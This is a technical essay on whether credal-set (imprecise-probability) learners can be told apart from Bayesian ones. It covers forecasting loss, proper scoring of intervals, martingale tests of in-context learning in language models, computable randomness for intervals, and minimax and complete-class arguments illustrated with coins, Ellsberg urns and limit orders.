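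If the data follow one of these sequences, the corresponding member loses about 0.81 bits per symbol. A mixture also incurs this loss, and only the members whose sequences match the data so far contribute to its forecast. On average over the sequences, their share of the prior shrinks fast enough to add at least another 0.81 bits per symbol. The total loss of at least about 1.62 bits is worse than the 1.58 bits lost by spreading the forecast evenly over the three symbols. Averaging a coin with chance 1/4, an even spread over the three symbols, and a forecaster for sequences that end in twos easily gives a good forecaster for this problem. This average is also a Bayesian mixture, but its components lie outside the class. The theorem therefore limits priors over a given class, but not priors over a larger hypothesis space.

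Ryabko advises modellers to enlarge the class until it contains the truth, even if parts of the data then become unpredictable, and to treat those parts as fair coin flips. In Kosoy's string, every second bit is zero and the rest could be anything. A Bayesian who follows Ryabko's advice is certain of the zeros and gives each remaining bit a probability of 1/2 of being one. She is also certain that about half of those remaining bits will be ones in the long run, which may be false. Yet no forecaster can guarantee a smaller log loss on them. Kosoy's example therefore doesn't give the credal-set learner an advantage in forecasting, and the Bayesian's false certainty can hurt her only when she has to bet on something like the share of ones.

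### A forecaster that needs negative weights

If we change the standard of comparison, the best forecaster may not be a mixture over the class. We can compare a forecaster on each record with whichever chance fits that record best in hindsight, instead of comparing it on average with someone who knows the chance. The normalized maximum likelihood forecaster minimizes the largest gap between a forecaster and that best fit.

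For two tosses and chances of heads between 1/4 and 3/4, the chance that best fits each record gives probability 9/16 to two heads, the same to two tails, and 1/4 to each mixed record. These add up to 13/8, so dividing each by 13/8 gives a proper distribution, with 9/26 each for two heads and two tails and 2/13 for each mixed record. On every record, its loss is log₂(13/8), or about 0.70 bits, above that of the best fit. Any other distribution gives some record less probability, so its gap on that record is larger.

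This forecaster announces 1/2 for the first toss and 9/13, about 0.69, after a head. A Bayesian with a prior over chances from 1/4 to 3/4 who also starts at 1/2 can't go above 5/8 after a head, so no such prior reproduces the forecasts. The smallest gap for any such prior on this standard is 0.85 bits. But the forecasts equal a weighted sum of fixed-chance coins if we allow a negative weight, with 10/13 on each of the chances 1/4 and 3/4, and −7/13 on the chance 1/2.

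In *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014) showed that the normalized maximum likelihood forecaster can be written as a mixture whose weights may be negative, and used this to compute its forecasts faster. A negative weight can't be a degree of belief, so here a respectable forecasting rule corresponds to no prior over the class.

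Widening the class beyond [1/4, 3/4] restores the match for two tosses. A Bayesian who gives equal weight to chances of about 0.19 and 0.81 makes the same forecasts, with no negative weights. An observer could rule her out only by knowing that she considers no chance outside [1/4, 3/4]. The forecaster has to know the length of the record beforehand, because after a first head it announces about 0.69 if it expects two tosses but about 0.66 if it expects three.

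### Learners that announce intervals

A credal-set learner might answer "between 1/4 and 3/4" instead of giving a single number. The chain-rule argument doesn't apply to such an answer, but a Bayesian can give the same one. She can report the range of her component forecasts, which are the predictions made by the individual hypotheses in her mixture. With the two-point prior, that range is [1/4, 3/4] before the first toss and after every toss, because new tosses change only the weights. Her interval stays fixed, just like that of a credal-set learner who updates each member separately. She could also make it shrink by leaving out hypotheses whose posterior weight falls below 1/100.

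The distinction is even less clear in machine learning. According to *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025), researchers typically construct lower probabilities from a set of probabilistic predictors by taking the smallest probability that any of them gives to an event. Averaging the same predictors would give a mixture instead.

A scoring rule can give a forecaster an incentive to report a single probability honestly. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who announces probability p of heads receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails, so she minimizes her expected penalty only by announcing the probability she believes. A score with this property is called strictly proper. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no real-valued score is strictly proper for imprecise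 forecasts.

The coin shows why, at least for a maximin learner and a score that extends Brier's to intervals. Announcing 1/2 brings a penalty of exactly 1/4 however the coin lands. To keep people with exact beliefs honest, the score must be set so that someone who is sure the coin is fair expects a penalty above 1/4 for announcing an interval. The learner's set [1/4, 3/4] includes 1/2, so its worst-case expected penalty for announcing that interval is also above 1/4. The learner therefore does better by announcing 1/2 than by reporting its interval.

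Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane avoided this problem with a lexicographic score, which ranks forecasts by one number and uses further numbers only to break ties. The score is strictly proper for a maximin learner, and also for one who follows Levi's rule and then applies maximin to the remaining options.

Later work makes the score depend on how people will use the forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, define proper scores relative to a decision problem and a set of possible data distributions. They also find that scoring well and being calibrated, which amount to the same goal for exact forecasts, can be different goals for imprecise ones.

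In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) have the decision maker tell the forecaster how she will combine the members of the set, using a rule chosen at random. In the coin example, if the forecaster knows that only the midpoint of the interval will count, [1/4, 3/4] and [0.4, 0.6] earn the same score, but if the weights on the two ends may vary, both ends matter. This can recover the set from a forecaster that has one and cooperates. It is less useful for telling the learners apart, since a Bayesian who is willing to misreport can still imitate the credal-set learner's answers, losing an amount of expected score that depends on the scoring rule.

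### Martingale tests of language models

Large language models can learn a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning, and many researchers have proposed that it is approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with the martingale property, which requires that, given the data so far, a result has the same probability for the next observation as for any later one.

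One can check it by letting the model generate some tosses from its own forecasts and averaging its later forecasts over many such runs. After one head, the two-point Bayesian's forecast is 5/8. An imagined second head would raise it to 0.7 and a tail would lower it to 0.5. Since she expects a head with probability 5/8, the average is still 5/8, so she passes. Falck and colleagues describe a failure as a kind of hallucination, in which the model creates knowledge from its own output. Their example is a company that uses a model to fill in the missing patients in a drug trial, where the prediction for a patient shouldn't depend on the order of the patients.

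Researchers gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models 50 simulated tosses of coins with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads. When the models generated 25 more tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. GPT-4 was the main exception. The models deviated more often when they generated 100 tosses. With data from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the same checks, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about symptoms and diseases in ordinary language. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

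That conclusion holds for Bayesians who think the order of the data is irrelevant, but not for one who expects the chance of heads to switch between 1/4 and 3/4 on one toss in ten. After one head, her forecast is 0.6 for the next toss but 0.58 for the toss after, so she fails the test even though she follows Bayes' rule exactly. A language model's forecasts might drift for a similar reason, because it learned from text, where a list of coin tosses can turn into something else. Falck and colleagues allow for this by keeping most of the generated runs short, since even a small chance of leaving the task at each step adds up over a long run.

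Failing the martingale test doesn't support the idea that a model holds a credal set, because the model still returns one distribution for each history and the chain-rule argument covers it. A maximin learner can also pass the test. For example, if it always forecasts 1/2, it satisfies the martingale property exactly. Passing doesn't establish a prior over fixed chances either, because the martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes martingale posteriors, which use forecasts in place of a prior and don't require the sequence to be exchangeable.

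Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the failures but ask how much they worsen the forecasts. They prove that when the data follow a Bayesian reference model, another forecaster's expected extra log loss is the sum of the divergences between the two sets of forecasts. After 256 tosses, the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had extra losses of only 0.020 and 0.011 bits, respectively, on the next toss, after the researchers mixed a 1% even spread into the forecasts to rule out extreme ones. The forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, especially after few examples. This makes the models good substitutes for a Bayesian forecaster on such tasks, though it doesn't show that they compute a posterior.

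The same tension appears in networks trained to make decisions. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, studied transformers that learn to choose among options with unknown rewards. In theory, such a model should imitate Thompson sampling if it has unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it. The researchers tested whether the model's choices stay the same when two histories share the same relevant totals, such as the numbers of successes and failures for each option. They also trained two variants to predict rewards so that they could run the martingale test. The models failed both kinds of test throughout, even when they earned nearly as much as Thompson sampling. Forcing the network to ignore the order of its history didn't remove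 the failures.

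## Whether data can show that they come from a set of distributions

In November 2018 the philosopher Marshall Abrams asked the mailing list of SIPTA, a society for research on imprecise probability, whether a computer could imitate an imprecise chance. An ordinary random number generator can produce zeros and ones with a chance of 0.7 for a one. Abrams wanted a generator with a chance of [0.6, 0.8], whose share of ones would stay in or near that range but keep varying instead of converging to a single value. The imprecision would then be a property of the data and not just of somebody's beliefs.

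Antonucci (2018), in *Are there imprecise analogues of pseudo-random number generators?*, replied that imprecision is "in the eye of the learner". If a source that jumps between distributions chooses among them by lottery, the data have a single distribution. For example, a coin whose chance of heads is redrawn before each toss, as 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, gives the same distribution of tosses as a fair coin, and no test can distinguish the two. The width of a learner's interval then depends on a setting in the learner's method. Antonucci mentions the imprecise Dirichlet model, which for a coin is the set of beta priors with a fixed sum α + β. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, lowering that sum from 2 to 1 narrows the interval from [2/3, 5/6] to [8/11, 9/11], and the tosses don't determine the sum.

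In the same thread, de Cooman (2018) described a source that alternates between two unfair coins, without a lottery. If the coins' chances of heads are 3/4 and 1/4, the share of heads settles at 1/2, but anyone who keeps offering bets at a fixed price, whether 1/2 or any other, can lose an unlimited amount. Only a learner whose interval includes all of [1/4, 3/4] is safe from such losses.

### Betting against an interval

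De Cooman was relying on a definition of randomness based on betting. *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (De Cooman and De Bock, 2017) extended it from exact forecasts to intervals. Before each toss, a player called Forecaster announces an interval for the chance of heads. Its lower end is the most he will pay for a ticket worth 1 if the coin lands heads, and its upper end is the least he will accept for one. His opponent, Sceptic, starts with a capital of 1 and can buy or sell at those prices, but she can't borrow. A sequence of tosses is computably random for the forecasts if no computable betting strategy makes Sceptic's capital grow without limit.

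Suppose Forecaster always announces 1/2 as the probability of heads, while the true probability alternates between 3/4 and 1/4. Sceptic can stake half her capital on heads at every odd toss and on tails at every even one. A win multiplies her capital by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If she wins 75 of the first 100 bets, the expected number, she has about 480,000 times what she started with. If Forecaster announces [1/4, 3/4] instead, she has to pay 3/4 for a ticket that pays 1 with probability at most 3/4, so she can't expect to gain.

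Every sequence is random for the interval [0, 1], because Forecaster then offers no bet on which Sceptic could profit. Narrower intervals exclude some sequences. *Randomness and Imprecision* (De Cooman and De Bock, 2021) reports that if a sequence is computably random for a constant interval, the long-run share of heads must stay inside that interval, even on a subsequence picked out by a computable rule. With the alternating coins, the share is 3/4 on odd tosses and 1/4 on even ones, so [1/4, 3/4] is the narrowest constant interval for which the sequence is random. If the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, the only constant interval that qualifies is [0, 1], although anyone who has spotted the pattern can predict every toss.

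Some sequences have no narrowest interval. In one of de Cooman and De Bock's examples, the chance on toss n alternates between above and below 1/2, differing from it by √(8/(n + 33)). The chances tend to 1/2, but Sceptic can still get rich against a fixed forecast of 1/2, because her capital's expected logarithmic growth on each toss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, and the squares 8/(n + 33) add up to infinity. She can't get rich against an interval that extends past 1/2 on both sides, however narrow, because only finitely many of the chances lie outside it.

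All these examples need an interval only because the forecast has to stay constant. A Bayesian who suspects that the coins alternate will soon announce 3/4 and 1/4 in turn, and Sceptic can't get rich against those forecasts. De Cooman's sequence is therefore compatible with Antonucci's view that a single distribution can always describe the source.

### An interval and a list with the same random sequences

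An interval can even have exactly the same random sequences as a system of single-number forecasts. Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *A Remarkable Equivalence between Non-Stationary Precise and Stationary Imprecise Uncertainty Models*, constructed such a system from a second random sequence. In the coin example, the construction goes as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin endlessly and write down the results as a list.
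2. For toss n of the coin under study, forecast 1/4 if entry n of the list is tails and 3/4 if it is heads.

A sequence of tosses is then computably random for these forecasts if and only if it is computably random for the constant interval [1/4, 3/4]. The theorem holds for any two different rational chances. The list must be computably random for some interval that excludes 0 and 1, but it doesn't have to come from a fair coin. *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman, 2022) extends the equivalence to every interval of positive width and to three other definitions of randomness. It also proves that the matching exact forecasts can't be constant or computable.

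The exact forecasts always lie in the interval, so they allow every bet that the interval allows. The other direction of the proof depends on Sceptic not knowing which forecast applies. She might want to buy a heads ticket for 1/2, which Forecaster accepts when his forecast is 1/4 but refuses when it is 3/4. A program that made only permitted bets and placed this one infinitely often would have to pick out infinitely many places where the list has tails without ever picking heads, which no program can do with a random list. So all but finitely many of her bets must be acceptable at both 1/4 and 3/4, and those are exactly the bets that the interval allows.

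This is a surprisingly weak test of exact forecasts. Suppose the coin has a fixed chance of 3/4. Its tosses are random for [1/4, 3/4], so they are also random for the list. But a Bayesian who is certain of the list expects about half the tosses to be heads, when about three quarters will be. If Sceptic could read the list, she would buy a heads ticket at a price of 1/4 whenever that was the forecast, and win three times out of four. For [0, 1], the matching forecaster announces 0 or 1 according to the list, so he is always certain and often wrong, yet every sequence counts as random for his forecasts. The equivalence therefore doesn't mean that a Bayesian with the list and a learner with the interval expect the same data.

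A much simpler way to find a single distribution for any record is to use the record itself. Persiau and colleagues point out that every sequence is random for a forecaster who correctly announces each toss in advance, so data alone can never show that no single distribution fits. They defend intervals on the practical ground that someone with a finite number of tosses could not learn an uncomputable list but might well learn an interval. That is a good reason to prefer the interval to the list, but not to every exact forecaster, since a very short program forecasts the alternating coins better than the interval does.

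### Sequences that defeat every computable forecaster

Some data require an interval forecast if we consider only computable forecasters. De Cooman and De Bock proved that for any interval there is a sequence that is random for that constant interval but not for any computable forecasting system whose intervals are all narrower by some fixed margin. In particular, the sequence is not random for any computable system of exact forecasts.

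The proof constructs a source that opposes every computable forecaster in turn. Each forecaster is a finite program, so we can number them. The source opposes the first on tosses 1, 3, 5 and so on, the second on tosses 2, 6, 10 and so on, and the third on tosses 4, 12, 20 and so on. Leaving aside some approximations, the chance of heads is 1/4 if the forecaster whose turn it is announces at least 1/2, and 3/4 otherwise. Every forecaster is therefore badly wrong infinitely often, on tosses that Sceptic can identify beforehand, and she gets rich by betting against him on those tosses alone. But the chance always stays within [1/4, 3/4], so she can't get rich by betting against that interval.

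No program could run this source, because no program can list all the forecasters that always give an answer while leaving out those that sometimes run forever. Yet the source has one exact chance for each toss, given the past. A Bayesian who was certain of those chances would forecast well, but she couldn't compute her forecasts. So the theorem's reason for using intervals depends on the limits of computation. The theorem doesn't give an example of data that come from a set of distributions but from no single one.

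If a program can compute the chances that a source uses, then with probability one the source's tosses are random for those chances. Such a source therefore has probability zero of producing a sequence that defeats every computable exact forecaster. No one could recognize such a sequence from a finite record, because a fair coin could have produced the same tosses.

De Cooman and De Bock also show that random sequences are rare in a topological sense. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite record has an extension that no member of the set begins with, and it is meagre if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. The random sequences for any constant interval other than [0, 1] form a meagre set. For every sequence outside some meagre set, the running share of heads comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 again and again. The random sequences for a fair coin are also meagre,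 so this kind of rarity isn't special to intervals.

### Frequencies that never settle

Abrams had asked for a share of ones that never settles on one value. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, studied when this happens. In their main model, the tosses are independent and each has an exact chance of heads from a given set, but the chance can differ from toss to toss. They describe the long run by the cluster points of the running share of heads, the values it keeps coming arbitrarily close to.

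For chances of 1/4 and 3/4, their theorem allows the cluster points to form any closed interval inside [1/4, 3/4], including a single point. Alternating the two chances on every toss gives the single point 1/2. If the low chance instead applies to tosses 4 and 5, the high one to 6 and 7, the low one to 8 to 11, the high one to 12 to 15, and so on with the block lengths doubling, the share of heads moves between 5/12 and 1/2 forever. If each block is much longer than everything before it, for instance with k! tosses in block k, the share swings across the whole interval. An ordinary random number generator that switches between 0.6 and 0.8 on this schedule does what Abrams wanted, but it has a single, computable distribution, so a frequency that never settles doesn't show that the data came from a set of distributions.

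The set can still be a useful description. In one of Fröhlich and Williamson's applications, a predictor must work well for several groups of people without using their group membership. Each group has its own distribution, and the set of those distributions describes the cases the predictor has to handle.

They also consider a model in which the set itself applies at every toss, with no particular sequence of chances behind the tosses. The model assigns an event the lowest and highest probabilities that any sequence of chances from the set gives it. For the event that the share of heads drifts over exactly [5/12, 1/2], those probabilities are 0 and 1. The model doesn't determine whether the share will settle or where it will drift, so a record that settles and one that wanders fit it equally well.

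Estimating the range of drift from data is correspondingly hard. In 1982, Peter Walley and Terrence Fine proposed taking the lowest running share of heads over a recent stretch, such as from toss √n to toss n. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for some sources this estimate never settles, because the share can drift so slowly that it looks constant over the whole stretch. They conjecture that no reasonable estimator succeeds for every source in the model.

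Looking for differences between subsequences is easier when one has chosen the subsequences beforehand. Fröhlich and Williamson cite a bound that Fierens and colleagues proved in 2009. Suppose we record the share of heads in all of 10,000 tosses, in the odd ones and in the even ones. The bound implies a probability below 1 in 20,000 that any of the three shares differs by 0.1 or more from the average chance of heads on its tosses. With the alternating coins, we would see about 3/4 heads on the odd tosses and 1/4 on the even ones. This is good evidence that the chance varies and that it sometimes gets close to each end of the interval. But this test can't detect variation that doesn't show up as a difference between the chosen subsequences, and if a lottery redraws the chance before each toss, there is nothing to detect.

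### An adversary aimed at one mixture

An adversary can also defeat a single Bayesian without opposing every computable forecaster. Before each toss, it computes the mixture's forecast f for heads. If f is at least 1/2, it sets the chance of heads to 1/4, and otherwise to 3/4. This is called a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's method of constructing a sequence that differs from every sequence on a list.

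If f is exactly 1/2, the mixture's expected excess log loss over someone who knows the chance is 0.19 bits per toss, the same as the minimax forecaster's worst case. This is about 0.131 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The excess grows as f rises above 1/2 or, when the chance is 3/4, as f falls below 1/2. So whatever its prior, the mixture's expected excess loss is at least 0.131 nats per toss, or 131 nats over 1,000 tosses.

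Some priors do considerably worse than this minimum. A Bayesian who believes in a fixed chance of either 1/4 or 3/4 keeps changing her mind, because the adversary pushes the tosses back towards equal numbers of heads and tails. Her average excess is about 0.275 nats per toss in the long run. With an even prior over the whole interval, she gradually becomes convinced that the coin is fair, and her average excess falls towards 0.131. If she believes the chance is redrawn for each toss, her average excess is exactly 0.131.

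A credal-set learner who has to name one number also announces 1/2, the minimax forecast. The learner then loses 0.131 nats per toss and therefore does no better against the adversary than the best Bayesians. When the forecast is always 1/2, the adversary always sets the chance to 1/4, so the source is a coin with a fixed bias. The Bayesian who considers only fixed chances of 1/4 and 3/4 would quickly learn this bias. Her total expected excess would never exceed ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the learner who always says 1/2 would lose 131 nats over 1,000 tosses.

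The strategy that defeats a given mixture can't have had positive weight in that mixture. If a hypothesis with weight w is true, the mixture's total expected excess loss is at most ln(1/w). For a weight of one in a million, that limit is 13.8 nats, and the adversary would push the excess loss past it within 106 tosses. Adding the strategy afterwards produces a new mixture that does well against the old adversary but can be defeated by a different one.

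For every mixture, there is a source that it never learns to forecast but that another mixture forecasts well. If the first mixture is computable, so is the source, and someone who saw only the tosses could describe them with a single computable distribution. The source always keeps the chance within [1/4, 3/4], so a credal-set learner who announces that whole interval is right about the chance on every toss. A Bayesian whose hypotheses all keep the chance within that interval can make the same true claim.

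## One decision problem: why a worst-case choice usually looks Bayesian

A learner that has to act must choose an option rather than report an interval. Suppose it can choose among three options on the coin whose chance of heads lies between 1/4 and 3/4: a bet that pays 1 on heads, a bet that pays 1 on tails, or a sure payment of 2/5. Each bet has a lower expectation of 1/4, so a maximin learner that must name one of the three takes the sure payment. No Bayesian would, because whatever probability she gives heads, at least one of the bets has an expectation of 1/2 or more.

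This problem tells the learners apart only if we forbid a fourth option, which is for the learner to toss a fair coin of its own and bet on whichever side it shows. If the main coin has chance p of heads, the learner wins with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is 1/2 for every p. The lower expectation is therefore 1/2, and the maximin learner prefers this option to the payment. A Bayesian who thinks the main coin is fair can make the same choice, because no option is worth more than 1/2 to her.

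### The saddle point

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 makes the example general. It needs three premises:

1. The credal set K is convex and compact. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, every closed set of distributions is compact.
2. The learner has finitely many basic options and may randomise among them freely, with any probabilities.
3. The expected payoff U(σ, P) is linear in the randomised choice σ and in the distribution P. Mixing two options half and half earns the average of their payoffs, and so does averaging two distributions.

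Under these premises,

max_σ min_{P∈K} U(σ, P) = min_{P∈K} max_σ U(σ, P).

On the left, the learner commits to a randomised choice and an opponent then picks the worst member of the set for it. On the right, the opponent picks a member first and the learner replies. The theorem says that the order makes no difference to the value, V. Let σ* be a maximin choice, and let P* be a member of the set that achieves the minimum on the right. Then

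V = min_{P∈K} U(σ*, P) ≤ U(σ*, P*) ≤ max_σ U(σ, P*) = V.

All the terms in this line must be equal, so σ* does as well against P* as any choice can, and a Bayesian who believes P* could choose σ* too. Game theorists call the pair (σ*, P*) a saddle point and P* the least favourable prior.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give exact conditions for such a pair to exist. They also identify P*, without first finding the maximin choice, as the member of the set under which the best reply does worst. In the coin example, someone who knows the chance p can win with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This winning probability is smallest at p = 1/2, so the least favourable prior treats the coin as fair.

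A Bayesian can match the worst-case choice even if the set isn't convex. If the set contained only the chances 1/4 and 3/4, neither would make the private coin a best choice, but she could put weight 1/2 on each to get the average she needs, 1/2. Closure matters a little more. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider a set in which the chance is above 0.4 and at most 0.75. The bet on heads and a sure payment of 0.4 then have the same worst-case value, so maximin permits either. But the bet is better under every chance in the set, and the only chance that would justify taking the payment is 0.4, which is not in the set.

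A worst-case choice can also match a Bayesian one only because it is among several choices the Bayesian ranks equally. A Bayesian who thinks a coin is fair is indifferent between betting on heads, betting on tails and letting a private coin decide, whereas a maximin learner strictly prefers the private coin. An observer who sees a learner use the private coin therefore can't rule out that it is Bayesian, though a Bayesian's beliefs give no reason to expect that choice. Grünwald and Dawid point out that when there are such ties, finding the least favourable prior doesn't help to find the maximin choice. A strictly proper score such as Brier's avoids this problem because the Bayesian then has only one best choice.

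### One policy for a whole run

The options in the theorem can be complete policies, including policies that learn. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves the equality for any finite set of Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed number of steps. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The policies can depend on everything that has happened so far.

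With the same credal set, spanned by the two fixed-chance laws 1/4 and 3/4, the learner now guesses each toss in turn and earns 1 for every correct guess. One maximin policy is to guess whichever side has come up more often, and to toss a private coin when the two are level. By symmetry, this policy has the same expected score under both laws, and therefore under every average of them. It is also a best policy for a Bayesian who gives the two laws equal weight, because the side that is ahead is always more probable on the next toss under her posterior. So the two learners can make the same guesses for any number of tosses.

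The credal-set learner gets about three quarters of its guesses right over a long run of tosses, even though pointwise conditioning would never narrow its interval. It learns because it chose the whole policy in advance. A learner that applied maximin separately to each toss, with the interval still at [1/4, 3/4], would keep guessing by tossing its private coin and get only half of its guesses right.

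So under these premises, a single policy chosen in advance for one fixed utility always has a matching prior, however long the run. The prior may change with the utility, the length of the run or the options on offer, which matters when the stakes change. The match can also be trivial. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that if the set includes an environment where every reward is zero, the worst-case prior can put all its probability on that environment, which makes every policy a best reply.

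They therefore concentrate on regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for someone who knows the environment. The minimax equality also holds for expected regret, so an agent that minimises its worst-case regret also has a matching prior. In their experiments, policies chosen this way were more robust than Bayesian policies with a uniform prior. An observer would see that difference, but it comes from the two policies having different priors.

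### Any choice that nothing beats

Rules other than maximin can also lead to choices that look Bayesian. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) studied statistical procedures whose expected loss depends on an unknown parameter. He proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that isn't Bayesian under any prior, there is a Bayesian procedure whose expected loss is no higher at any value of the parameter (the complete class theorem). Someone who judges procedures only by expected loss can therefore ignore the non-Bayesian ones without doing worse.

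In 1984 the game theorist David Pearce proved a closely related lemma. In a finite two-player game, a strategy is a best reply to some belief about the opponent if and only if no mixed strategy does strictly better whatever the opponent does. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, says that Pearce was not the first to discover this equivalence and calls it the Wald–Pearce lemma. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends the lemma from finite to compact sets of strategies.

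The hard direction of the lemma follows quickly from the minimax theorem. Suppose a learner chooses a, and no mixture of options beats a under every distribution in its credal set. Look at the advantage of σ over a,

D(σ, P) = U(σ, P) − U(a, P).

No σ guarantees a positive advantage over a, and choosing a itself guarantees zero, so max_σ min_P D(σ, P) = 0. By the minimax theorem, the credal set has a member P* for which max_σ D(σ, P*) is also zero. No σ does better than a under P*, so a Bayesian who believes P* could choose a.

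This argument assumes only that the learner avoids any option that a mixture of other options beats under every member of the credal set. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, prove a general version and stress that the matching belief can come from the credal set itself. An observer who knows the credal set therefore can't rule out a Bayesian explanation of the choice by objecting that the prior would have to be extreme.

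Schervish and colleagues use the three coin options to compare decision rules. If the learner can't randomise, maximin selects only the sure payment. Levi's rule, which requires an option to be best under some member of the credal set, selects only the two bets. Walley's more permissive rule allows all three, because it rejects an option only if another single option beats it under every member. If the learner can randomise and the set is closed, Levi's and Walley's rules always agree. In this example, both rules and maximin then reject the payment.

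Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, applies this result to the debate about Knightian uncertainty. He imagines a "Waldian", who approaches decisions as Wald approached statistics. Her preferences may disagree with expected utility, but she always chooses as if she maximised it. In the coin example, a maximin Waldian values each bet at 1/4 and the private coin at 1/2. No Bayesian has those three values, since the value of the private coin would have to be the average of the values of the bets. But we can't detect the disagreement if we only see her toss the coin.

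### An urn with 49 white balls

Greinecker and Kuzmics give a sharper version of the coin example, adapted from Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments of 1961. One urn holds 49 white and 51 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, each white or black, in unknown proportions. A person may bet on drawing white from the known urn, white from the unknown urn or black from the unknown urn, and the prize is the same for each bet.

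Betting on the known urn wins with probability 0.49. Any prior over the unknown urn gives white or black a probability of at least 1/2, so no prior supports the bet on the known urn. A maximin learner that allows for any composition of the unknown urn still prefers the known urn, because a bet on either color in the unknown urn wins with probability 0 if that urn holds only the other color. For the same reason, neither of those bets beats the known urn under every composition.

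The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that such a person should toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on. If the unknown urn holds k white balls, the toss gives her a winning probability of

½ · k/100 + ½ · (100 − k)/100 = ½,

which beats 0.49 for every k. The maximin learner agrees, because it now has an option with a lower expectation of 1/2. Raiffa's reply doesn't require anyone to accept a prior. It only requires her to consider an option that was missing from the list.

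The reply fails if she can't randomise, or if she has to give up too much to do so. The known urn works like a private coin that lowers her chance of winning by one percentage point, so under maximin, anyone who has to give up more than that for the toss should choose the known urn. A Bayesian would give up nothing for the toss because, according to Kleine Buening and colleagues, every prior has at least one best policy that doesn't randomise. Someone's willingness to give up something for randomness is therefore evidence that they aren't Bayesian, provided that the observer has ruled out other reasons for wanting it.

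She also has to stick to the result of the toss. If it assigns her the bet on black, the worst case of that bet is 0, and the known urn looks better again. She will go ahead with the bet if she chose a plan in advance and follows it, but if she applies maximin again after the toss, she will go back to the known urn.

Finally, the coin must be secret. If somebody fills the unknown urn after seeing the coin land, he can put in only white balls when she is going to bet on black and only black balls when she is going to bet on white. She then wins with probability 0, and the known urn is the safe choice. Infra-Bayesian theory usually allows for this by treating the random number generator as part of the environment. The agent chooses which generator to use, and the environment returns both the generator's output and the consequences. The generator may then be biased, or the consequences may depend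 on its output in a way that hurts the agent.

A prior over the coin's result and the urn's contents doesn't restore the match on its own. If the contents don't depend on her bet, one of the direct bets on the unknown urn still wins with probability at least 1/2. She can justify betting on the known urn only by believing that the unknown urn's contents depend on her choice, for example because somebody fills it after hearing her bet.

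### When a random price replaces the coin

Greinecker and Kuzmics show that Raiffa's reply is relevant to financial markets, even though people rarely decide how to invest by tossing a coin. Uncertainty about future prices often serves the same purpose as the coin.

In their example, an asset will eventually be worth 1 or −1. Suppose the probability of 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4, so the asset's expected value is between −1/2 and 1/2. A trader who cares only about expected profit can buy or short-sell up to one unit. A Bayesian buys one unit if the price is below her expected value and sells one if it is above. A maximin trader does nothing if the price is between −1/2 and 1/2, because she would expect to lose by buying under some probabilities in the range and by selling under others. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang used this argument in 1992 to explain why some people stay out of the stock market.

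A single refusal to trade at a price of 0.2 also fits a Bayesian who expects the asset to be worth exactly 0.2 and is indifferent. No single prior fits refusals at both 0.2 and −0.2. But many markets let people place limit orders, which combine these separate decisions into one by setting how much to buy or sell at each price before the price is known.

Suppose that the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1 and carries no information about the asset's final value. Compare two orders:

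- The cautious order buys one unit below −1/2, sells one above 1/2 and does nothing in between.
- The cut-off order buys one unit at every price below 0 and sells one at every price above 0.

The cut-off order makes extra purchases with probability 1/4, at an average price of −1/4, and extra sales with probability 1/4, at an average price of 1/4. The extra purchases and sales balance on average, so the asset's final value x cancels out:

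¼(x + ¼) + ¼(¼ − x) = ⅛.

The cut-off order therefore earns 1/8 more in expectation than the cautious order, whether the asset ends up worth 1 or −1, so a maximin trader who places her order in advance rejects the cautious one. Her best order is the cut-off at 0, which a Bayesian who thinks both final values equally likely would also choose.

The general theorem covers traders who don't know how prices and final values are related. It assumes that either no single price has positive probability or the trader is never risk-seeking. She must also follow expected utility when the odds are known, and never pick an order if another is better under every model she considers possible. Any limit order she chooses then maximises expected utility for some belief, with the same attitude to risk. The proof first uses Pearce's lemma to show that if no random mixture of orders beats an order, some belief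 makes that order optimal. It then shows that whenever a random mixture beats an order, some single order does too, so she never has to randomise.

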